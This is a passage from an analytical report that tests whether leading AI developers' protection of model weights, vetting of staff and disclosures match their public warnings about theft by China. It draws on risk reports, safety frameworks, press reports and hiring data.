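But Meta acts as though it can protect some of its work from theft. In 2023, it promised to secure its unreleased frontier models and to give access to the weights only to people whose jobs required it. More recently, according to Constantin, it has kept employees who don't work in its Superintelligence Lab out of the lab's building. These precautions would be largely pointless if Meta thought nothing could stop a thief. They make more sense if it is worried about competitors and leaks, or thinks its newest work is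 worth protecting for longer.

OpenAI also released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, five months after telling the White House that America's lead over China was narrow. Neither was as capable as its best closed models. The release also fits OpenAI's stated wish to spread American models abroad.

Critics can judge whether a release contradicts a company's warnings by comparing the model with the best one Chinese developers had on that date. Publishing a stronger model gives those developers something they would otherwise have had to build or steal. Publishing a weaker one gives away little of the company's lead, though it may still save them some work, as Llama did for DeepSeek.

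## Checking how well model weights are protected

A company can spend a lot of money and time on security and still leave its weights easy to steal, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. The test therefore also has to examine the protection itself. Outsiders see little of it directly, so they have to rely on evidence that varies widely in quality.

### Grading the evidence

A promise is the weakest evidence, since a company can make one before doing any of the work. A written promise is still useful because critics can return to it later and can often tell from its wording which thieves the company has decided not to try to stop.

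A company's description of its controls is somewhat better evidence. A claim such as "Two people must approve every request for the weights" is specific enough that an employee could expose it if it were false. But the company chooses what to describe and tends to leave out its weaknesses, so its admissions deserve more weight than its boasts. A company that says a foreign state could steal its weights is probably telling the truth, although it might exaggerate if it wanted the government to pay for its security.

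Outside reviewers without access to a company's systems have to work from published documents, interviews and whatever they can see from the internet. They are more independent than the company, but they can miss both strong and weak defences.

Reviewers with access can provide the best evidence if they assess whether an attacker such as Chinese intelligence could get around a company's security procedures. Many companies pay auditors to check that they follow their own procedures, but an auditor can confirm this without considering whether the procedures would stop such an attacker.

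Companies also hire teams to attack their systems. Reaching the weights proves that a weakness exists, but failing to reach them is much weaker evidence that the weights are safe. If a team makes ten independent attempts, each with the same chance of success, and all of them fail, the success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. In the earlier example of a thief who keeps trying, the company had to push the success rate below 0.5%. Demonstrating that would take about 600 failures in a row, and the hired team would probably still be less capable than a state. A good review therefore has to examine how the defences work as well as count failed attacks.

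### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security that lists the same ten controls Anthropic described in the February *Risk Report* (2026). A security blogger summarised the appendix in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

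Four of Anthropic's security measures make stolen passwords less useful. Employees log in with hardware keys that do not work on fake login pages, and only approved company devices can connect to systems that contain weights. Powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the login details are correct.

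Three more controls make the weights harder to move. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, blocks anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, and separates its networks so that a break-in to one does not give access to the others. The remaining controls require a second employee to approve access to the weights, allow only pre-approved software on employees' devices, and collect activity logs in one place, where automated tools check them for anything unusual.

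These are serious measures, and some resemble what RAND calls for at SL3. The limit on outgoing data resembles an SL4 measure, but RAND calls for hardware to enforce that limit, and Anthropic describes only a network-level restriction.

Anthropic's list of ten controls did not change between February and August, despite the company-wide security effort that spring. The company's defences presumably improved, but outsiders could not tell from the list. In February, Anthropic gave no figures for how many people could get approval to access the weights, how fast data could leave, or how many copies existed. In August, it withheld caveats on six of the controls and did not say which six. Publishing the caveats might have helped a thief, but a caveat can completely change what a control means, for example if the control does not yet cover the newest data centre.

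Anthropic was clearer about the attackers it does not expect to stop. It designed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to stop most attackers outside governments, including criminals and corporate spies. The February report excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last term covers any insider, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

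Anthropic's own standard is lower than SL3 in one respect, because RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates. It is also well short of SL4, the minimum needed to match Anthropic's warnings about the Chinese Communist Party.

According to Faisal, Anthropic admitted in August that security for models at least as capable as its Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop the attackers it had excluded, and that it was investing heavily to become able to. This is strong evidence about Anthropic, which knows its own systems and had little reason to invent a weakness. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and benefits if customers think nobody else does better.

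Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computers from many suppliers, some with less mature security than others. Its models are becoming more attractive to skilled attackers faster than its defences are improving. And as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes a better option for anyone it has shut out. So if a company fears both copying and theft but spends money only on stopping copying, it may push some copiers towards stealing its weights.

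Some copies of Anthropic's models are kept in much more secure environments. In February, the company was supplying Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work on an accredited network. But the most capable version of Claude Gov was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold through ordinary commercial clouds, so a thief who wanted the underlying model could target one of those copies instead.

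Anthropic did not have to publish most of this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the August disclosures alarming but still ended up thinking slightly better of the company, partly because it had chosen to reveal them. A company that admits its weaknesses can easily look worse than one that discloses nothing, so comparisons between companies need care.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

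Anthropic has narrowed its promise to protect model weights since it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table shows the main changes for models that need ASL-3 protection.

| Version | Date | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Attackers outside governments are unlikely to succeed, and states can succeed only at significant expense |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Strong protection against most attackers, including employees, but not against states that specifically target Anthropic |
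| 2.2 | May 2025 | The same, but also excluding insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Much the same aim, without a fixed list of required controls |

The timing of the May 2025 change drew the most criticism. The change took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic could have kept the broader promise and released the model later. An honest narrow promise is better than a broad one the company cannot keep, but the choice to narrow the promise rather than delay the release is a small piece of evidence about Anthropic's priorities.

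In version 3, Anthropic dropped the list of required controls because it had found such lists "overly rigid". Lists go out of date, and a company can satisfy one while ignoring a newer threat. But an outsider can more easily check whether a company uses a particular control than whether it is "highly protected" against most attackers.

Version 3 also separated what Anthropic would do alone from the more ambitious measures it recommended for the whole industry. To explain why it could not commit to everything by itself, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. That judgement is a good reason not to promise SL5, but RAND did not say the same about SL4.

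Anthropic revised version 3 four more times by 8 July 2026, so critics judging a decision need to note which version was in force when it was made.

As Anthropic's warnings about China grew, it promised less protection against states. In 2023, it said that even a state would find its weights expensive to steal. By May 2026, when it published its paper on competition with China, its promise no longer covered states that specifically target it. Its actual defences may well have become stronger over the same period, since the 2023 promise was about models it had not yet built.

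### Whether the promise covers cloud providers' staff

Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' computers. In February 2026, customers could use its best model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. Whoever controls those computers may be able to access the weights.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this puts Anthropic in breach of its own policy. His argument has four steps:

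1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are companies that could have such teams.
3. With a senior executive's approval, a team at one of them could get almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights.
4. A competent team with that much access could probably extract them.

The obvious reply is that Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders. If suppliers' staff count as insiders, the exclusion would cover a cloud engineer who can reach the machines, because that engineer has access to systems that process the weights. Amazon and Google have also invested billions in Anthropic, and they would risk their cloud businesses if customers learned they had stolen from one of them.

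Neither point fully answers Habryka. The promise to stop corporate spies has no stated exception for the companies with the best access. And if the insider exclusion covers everyone at a supplier who can reach the machines, the promise offers little protection where physical theft would be easiest. The argument that Amazon would have too much to lose is convincing for its executives, but it barely applies to an individual employee who takes a bribe.

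The dispute matters less for this test because the feared thief is the Chinese state. On either reading, Anthropic's exclusions cover a state that recruits a cloud provider's employee. Habryka may have found a broken promise about corporate spies, but Anthropic had already stopped promising to protect against theft by the Chinese state.

Any developer that rents its computers, including OpenAI, has the same problem, because its weights are only as safe as its least secure supplier. Google has an advantage because it owns most of the data centres it uses, though it still has to guard against its own technicians.

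### What the other developers promise and disclose

The other leading developers have also published safety frameworks. They revise these frameworks often, so each description below applies to the version from the date given.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". A model rated High requires security controls that include layered defences, limited access and independent audits. OpenAI did not tie those controls to a RAND level or say which attackers they should stop. For Critical models, it promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. That is a demanding promise if OpenAI keeps it, but it also shows that OpenAI had not yet worked out what security such a model would need.

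In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that access to sensitive research systems could require approval from several people, and that it kept the storage for its weights off the public internet. It also said that a leading security consultancy had tried to break into its research environment. An outside review with this kind of access is the best kind of evidence, but OpenAI did not publish the results. In July 2025, when it first treated a product as High because of the product's knowledge of biology, OpenAI described its protection in one paragraph that mentioned access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. The paragraph includes much of what is in Anthropic's list, in less detail.

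The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could seriously help people planning cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. It recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

SL2 is not meant to stop a major criminal group, so Google's recommendation would let such a group steal a model that is dangerous in criminal hands. Google also says that one company's security does much less good if others do not follow, and that its own adoption may depend on theirs. Waiting for others is reasonable when several companies have equally dangerous models, since a thief will choose the easiest target. It makes less sense for a company that is ahead, because only its weights would give the thief something new.

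Google's framework is still a promise about future models and does not show what Google has built. Google has also said much less about China than its competitors, so it needs at most SL3 to match its stated fears. It could have the same security as OpenAI but fall less short of the level that would match those fears.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 promises to secure models that Meta considers too dangerous to release. For the most dangerous kind, Meta would stop development and protect the model from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The second condition makes the promise very hard to break, because Meta could skip any measure it judged too expensive.

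xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made a bolder claim in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It said it had already put in place security that could keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. If true, that would put xAI somewhere near SL3 against outsiders. But xAI gave outsiders little they could use to check it. A bare claim of success deserves less weight than Anthropic's admission of failure, even though it describes better security. It also says nothing about whether xAI could stop a state.

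### Whether anyone has a plan

AI Lab Watch, a website where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues more broadly that the companies have no credible plan for securing the weights of the models that will matter most.

The frameworks give this argument some support. OpenAI made a promise about Critical models before specifying the security they would need. Google named SL4 as the right level for a model that can automate AI research. That sets a target, but a plan would also include dates, a budget, a person in charge and a decision about what the company will do if the model is ready before the security is.

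Companies can answer that a detailed security plan would help attackers. This justifies keeping some details private, such as which building will get new defences first, but not withholding a target security level and the date for reaching it. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its safety and security goals, so some disclosure of this kind is possible.

No company can write the whole plan for reaching SL5 alone, because SL5 requires chips that nobody sells yet and possibly vetting that only a government can do. Anthropic and OpenAI staff have contributed to the draft SL5 standard, which suggests that somebody at each company is planning. However, helping to write a standard takes only a few people's time, and neither company has committed to meeting it by a particular year. AI Lab Watch is right that the public has not seen a credible plan, but private plans may exist, and an auditor could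 check fairly quickly.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Mehta describes both as below SL3. The difference doesn't matter to a company that fears China, since SL3 is not designed to stop a state.

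Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said she and others had been warning about this for years. Anne Neuberger said the companies' security spending didn't match their words, and that the government should require them to do more.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because reviewers who cannot see a company's systems cannot credit defences it keeps secret. The public has not seen how RAND reached its ratings and knows about them only from two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

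But the objection does not change the main finding about Anthropic. In August, Anthropic, which has access to its own systems, said it could not stop a state using new attack methods. At best, a closer look might show that it fully meets SL3 instead of falling just short, or that it has reached SL4 in some areas. It might also show that its security is weaker than it appears, since reviewers with access would be more likely to find a forgotten copy of the weights.

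The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because the company has made no similar admission. Its rating rests on the reviews and on people such as Rosen who have studied the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, also puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This agreement adds some support for the rating, but perhaps not much, because outsiders tend to read the same documents and talk to the same people.

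OpenAI and Anthropic could resolve much of the disagreement by letting RAND or another reviewer inspect their security. A company that rejects a rating because the reviewers lacked access can give them access. Each new person with access adds risk, and a company might reasonably insist on choosing the reviewer and keeping the details secret. It could still publish the overall security level and the date of the review.

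On this evidence, Anthropic's security is one or two levels below what its warnings call for, depending on how badly it thinks China wants its models. OpenAI is probably about as vulnerable to a state attacker, but its statements commit it to less security.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined by the following summer. One of the eight commitments was to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to guard unreleased model weights. The companies agreed to give access only to people who needed it for their jobs and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

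In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and used it to grade all 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. The average score across all the commitments was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%. On weight security, the average was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

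A zero means that Wang and colleagues found nothing public that earned a mark. A company with excellent defences would score zero if it disclosed nothing about them, and one with mediocre defences could score quite well by describing them clearly in public. Wang and colleagues used public information for every commitment, but companies can justify secrecy about security more easily than about any other subject. The especially low score for weight security could therefore reflect extra secrecy, less effort or both.

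The 16 companies also included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which are not leading developers of the most powerful models. A spy seeking the world's best model would have little interest in some of the 16, so an average that counts them all equally is a poor guide to the few companies that matter most to this test.

The score is much better evidence about accountability. Two years after the companies made a public promise, most had given the public no way to tell whether they had kept it. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies making such commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify. A useful disclosure would not need to reveal much. For instance, the public could learn a lot from just the number of people who can access the weights, which would be of little use to a thief.

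### What disclosure rules add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires some of this disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. They must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it.

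SB 53 attaches legal consequences to what were voluntary descriptions of how developers protect model weights, which makes those descriptions better evidence. But it sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by honestly describing weak protection. The developer can also remove details that would endanger its security or trade secrets if it explains why. Anthropic addresses the requirements in separate compliance documents rather than in its risk reports.

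The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every 11 minutes. Embarrassment and lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents.

The law also requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and used it for research, the developer would probably never have to report it.

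The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to EU regulators within five days of learning about it. They must also set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they intend to stop. To run the test, a critic could compare the attackers a company lists for regulators with the rival it warns legislators about.

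But most of that information goes to regulators, and the public may see only a summary. Signing the code is voluntary, though the underlying EU law requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, could produce the outside reviews that are now missing. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before it is settled what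 the auditors should check. The public could compare all six companies on the same scale for the first time if the standards cover the theft of weights and the auditors can publish a rating. But if the standards cover only whether each company follows its own procedures, Anthropic could pass without being any better able to stop the state it warns about.

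## Checking insider controls and the vetting of staff

A company with strong outer defences could still lose its most important work through its own staff. A researcher who knows a valuable training method can leave with that knowledge however secure the building is. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data do little to stop an employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a think tank's study of Chinese economic espionage, ranks insiders as the most damaging route for theft.

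### Why the number of people matters

Suppose that 1,000 employees can each copy a company's weights, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing them to a foreign state in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If better vetting halved each person's risk, that chance would fall to 39%. If the company instead cut the number of people with access to 50, it would fall to about 5%. If the company also required two people to act together to copy the weights, it would fall to about 0.1%.

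These inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that each employee's decision is independent. Real spies would concentrate on the remaining 50 people, and a busy colleague might approve a request without reading it. But cutting the list still protects more than all but the best vetting, and it costs less.

The main way to protect a training method that is easy to explain is to tell fewer people about it. Requiring approval by two people cannot protect it, because anyone who understands the method can explain it without a second person. Researchers told Gladstone AI for its 2025 study, *America's Superintelligence Project*, that experts could pass on some methods in a ten-minute conversation, and that a single one might make training ten times more efficient. At the usual rate of improvement, roughly threefold a year, that would equal about two years of progress.

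### What an observer can look for

| Control | What it helps prevent | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited by need | One recruited employee reaching everything | How many people can copy the weights or read the main code |
| Approval by two people | An employee copying the weights alone | Whether any job is exempt |
| Separated offices | Overheard conversations and glimpsed documents | Whether staff from other projects can walk in |
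| Background checks | Hiring someone with a false identity or hidden ties | Which jobs require checks, and how deep they go |
| Continuing checks | Missing someone whom a spy recruits after hiring | How often checks recur, and whether they cover executives |
| Control of suppliers' workers | A spy getting in through a less careful employer | Whether the developer sets and audits the supplier's vetting |
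| Rules on departing staff | People taking files to their next job | How soon access ends, and whether anyone reviews recent downloads |

Background checks only examine a person's past. Someone can pass one honestly and two years later get into debt or come under pressure from a foreign government. Executives are hard to check because they can overrule the people checking them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, warned that an approach to an executive may begin with a business introduction or over drinks, and that by the time security staff object, the executive may not want to listen. He advised companies to give other people a way to intervene, as Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*.

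Rules on departing staff protect ideas least. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave on Friday and start at another developer on Monday. Trade secret law still applies, but it is much harder to prove that someone reused an idea than that they copied a file.

### Divided offices and intelligence hires

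The Financial Times described several companies' precautions in November 2026, relying partly on people familiar with their plans. According to Constantin's summary, OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. In August 2025, it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

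These measures reduce eavesdropping and casual talk, but walls are of limited use if staff can read about the same project on their laptops. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, and anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The size and complexity of the code may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use AI agents to search it.

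OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store contains neither the weights nor all of its code. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, which one of the five confirmed. The dispute is about how many valuable methods remained in the shared store, and for how long. If OpenAI's best methods stayed easy for staff to read for a year after its March 2025 warning to the White House, its security did not match the prediction based on its fear of rivals catching up. The public evidence does not settle whether they did.

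OpenAI did make one major change before October, when an engineer accused of planting a recording device in its offices was arrested. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. If the source is right, this resembles Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers in the spring. Reassigning engineers is better evidence of concern than installing a turnstile, because it takes them away from other work.

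Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but "strict" could mean a criminal records check or months of interviews. In 2025, it set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, and Roy Blunt, a former senator. Such a council can give good advice, but it costs little and can also help a company sell to the government, so it is weak evidence that the company fears spies.

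Hiring figures are more useful. Ma reports a count by Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks workforce data, of people hired for counterintelligence work:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Part of the rise would have happened anyway, because fast-growing companies hire more people in almost every role. The amounts are also small. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so even if all 56 of Anthropic's recruits earned $500,000, they would cost $28 million a year. That is about a sixth of the $174 million in the worked example, and less than 0.2% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in early 2026. But the companies might hire more if they could. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that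 demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

OpenAI's job adverts suggest that it now expects more capable opponents. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, compares two of them. In early 2024, OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. By November 2026, it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offered up to $500,000 plus shares. The new job includes checking suppliers and looking for threats before they cause an incident. An advert shows what a company wants, but the post may stay empty for months.

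### False identities and contractors

Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on people after they joined. The first statement is stronger evidence than most risk warnings because it describes something that has already happened, but it does not show that China was responsible. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, often just to earn wages. Anthropic also did not say in the quoted warning how many impostors there were or whether any got a job.

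Anthropic's checks on its suppliers' workers were much too weak to be called "strict". Like other developers, it pays outside firms for people who help train its models by talking to them and rating the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that about 50,000 people had this access over eleven months, and that the outside firms had vetted them. Many of those firms could not have screened out even the lower category of chemical and biological attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic added that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

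These workers could talk to the models, which is very different from copying the weights. But their conversations bypassed the filters that block help with biological weapons, and no review system received a record of them. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few contractors misused their access in a separate incident.

This access would have been an inefficient way to distil a model. The workers produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each. At that rate, a Chinese developer would have needed about 6,000 insiders to collect the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

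The gap matters more for Anthropic's fear of misuse. For seven months after the company barred Chinese-owned customers in September 2025, someone working for Chinese intelligence could probably have reached unfiltered models by taking a job at a labelling firm. Anthropic therefore failed the prediction based on that fear for those months. The failure looks like an oversight, since Anthropic said its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and no competitor has published anything comparable about its own contractors.

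### What Gladstone's interviews add

Gladstone AI spent 12 months on its study and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They included researchers and executives at leading AI companies, former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, lawyers and people who build data centres. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and parts of the text are blacked out.

A former OpenAI researcher made the most specific allegation about insiders, describing one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights from its servers undetected. Security staff and managers allegedly knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months. If that was still true a year after OpenAI had warned about theft, it would meet the main condition for failing the theft prediction. However, Gladstone gave no dates for the flaws, and the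 researcher did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed them.

Gladstone's broader claims have less support. A former defence official judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Gladstone went further, advising readers to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret those companies have. It offered no direct evidence that China had obtained any particular secret from all of them. Similar Chinese methods would not prove theft, because Chinese researchers can make important advances on their own. Gladstone itself credits DeepSeek with three new techniques that made training more than ten times as efficient.

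There are good reasons for anonymity here, since employees who speak openly about weak security could lose their jobs. But readers cannot tell how many of the 100 people had worked at an AI company, how recently, or whether several were repeating the same rumour. People worried about security are also more likely to agree to an interview about it. Gladstone also advises government agencies and recommended a larger government role, so alarming findings help its case. Its interviews are a good reason to ask OpenAI about the two flaws, but they cannot show how common such flaws are.

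Several researchers told Gladstone that security had improved somewhat over the previous year. Gladstone thought that most executives underestimate how effective foreign spies are. Another former OpenAI researcher disagreed and guessed that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger but did not care, because the government would punish bad security lightly, while they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. The researcher claimed no direct knowledge of what the leaders thought.

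### What former officials told Congress

On 21 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the companies that build the most capable AI models. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the response to foreign spying had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American companies.

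Both were mainly criticising the government. DiMolfetta notes that the White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework, as it has for quantum technology. The hearing therefore supports the companies' claim that they lack help more than it supports the charge that they are insincere. The witnesses had spent their careers in or around national security, so they could be expected to want more resources for it, but they may still be right about the gap.

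Lyons (2026), a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies resist economic espionage, told a Senate committee in April that the scale of China's effort was "staggering" and that neither companies nor the government had matched it. Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, proposed that the government supply classified warnings and help with investigations and vetting, while companies meet serious standards for monitoring staff with privileged access and for checking suppliers.

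### What companies cannot easily do

A private company cannot grant a security clearance. It can ask applicants about their past and pay a firm to check public records, but it cannot search intelligence files for a recruit's contacts with a foreign spy agency. Security professionals told Gladstone that even the Top Secret clearance process overlooks useful information, including some that anyone can find online.

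AI developers were also not getting regular intelligence about the threats they faced, Gladstone found. In *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, but some executives call the help one-sided. A company might not know that a foreign service has approached one of its researchers, even if a government agency does. Government help may also be shrinking, since ITIF found that changing priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had weakened efforts against Chinese theft.

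US law limits the crudest kind of screening. Employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, or prefer one group of legally protected workers over another because of citizenship. The law makes exceptions for jobs subject to official national security requirements, but a company cannot create such a requirement itself. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, after the company had said that export rules restricted whom it could hire. The department dropped the case in 2025, but the risk of a similar suit gives a company's lawyers reason to be cautious. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff.

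Excluding foreigners would do a company serious harm even if it were legal. A senior researcher at one leading company told Gladstone that "well over 50%" of researchers at such companies were born abroad, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, but nobody disputes that American AI depends heavily on immigrants. A company that turned them away might lose more of its lead than it would through spying, and some of them would go to work for its rivals.

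Nationality is also a poor guide to who might leak. Intelligence officers told Gladstone that China puts pressure on people through their relatives and property there, and that it targets some US citizens of Chinese descent in the same way. Treating every such person as a suspect would be unjust, and it would miss anyone China recruited with money. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that some participants in the June 2026 hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures. It would be fairer to ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about outside employers, foreign funding and unusual downloads. Feith similarly recommends attention to conduct and undisclosed affiliations.

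Dividing up knowledge can also hinder research, because researchers often improve a method by hearing about a colleague's failed experiment, which they can't do if neither may discuss the work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Gladstone suspects that many of the best researchers would accept strict security because they see the work as a calling, but nobody has tested this at a leading company.

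### Which gaps would be telling

These constraints excuse some missing controls much better than others. It would be unfair to expect a private company to vet people as thoroughly as the CIA does, or to divide its research into dozens of sealed projects without government help. A sincere company might also delay monitoring employees' messages because monitoring could drive good people away.

Without a clearance system, a company can still count the people who can copy its best model and remove access for those who don't need it. Requiring a second person's approval is somewhat inconvenient, but Anthropic already does it. Meeting recruits in person and checking their documents would catch many false identities. Ending access on an employee's last day and reviewing their recent downloads takes a few hours per person. A company can also let staff report pressure from a foreign government without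 fear of losing their jobs, which would help most with the people China is most likely to threaten. If a company warned about theft and still lacked several of these measures a year later, that would be fairly strong evidence that it had not taken its warning seriously.

Basic checks on contractors are cheap as well. At an assumed $100 each, checking 50,000 workers would cost $5 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every two and a half hours in the first half of 2026. These checks could reveal some false identities and criminal records, but they would not catch a trained spy.

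Restricting a shared code store disrupts work more, because engineers have to request files they used to open freely. A company's failure to restrict access is stronger evidence of its priorities when someone has asked for the restriction. Nobody seems to have noticed Anthropic's contractor gap for eleven months. Reuters' five sources said that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

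## Reading leaks, thefts and break-ins as evidence

Counting a company's known break-ins is a poor way to judge its security. The public hears about a break-in only if someone notices and discloses it, and a company with better security is more likely to notice one.

Suppose one developer suffers ten break-ins over several years, notices one of them, and has an even chance of disclosing it. The expected number of disclosed break-ins is 0.5. A second developer has better defences and suffers four break-ins, but it notices three and discloses all three. Anyone who judged the two by their disclosed break-ins would think the second developer was six times worse.

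A lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence that none happened. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has copied a company's weights, and that such a theft would become public only 10% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate to about 47%. The right drop may be even smaller, since many of RAND's experts said that top-tier state attacks rarely become public.

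The cases that become public are not typical. Someone who posts stolen files online gets noticed immediately. An employee who leaves for a competitor gives the old employer a reason to check the logs and call a lawyer. A spy agency that copies a model and keeps quiet draws no such attention, so the known cases probably overrepresent hobbyists and departing employees relative to spies.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

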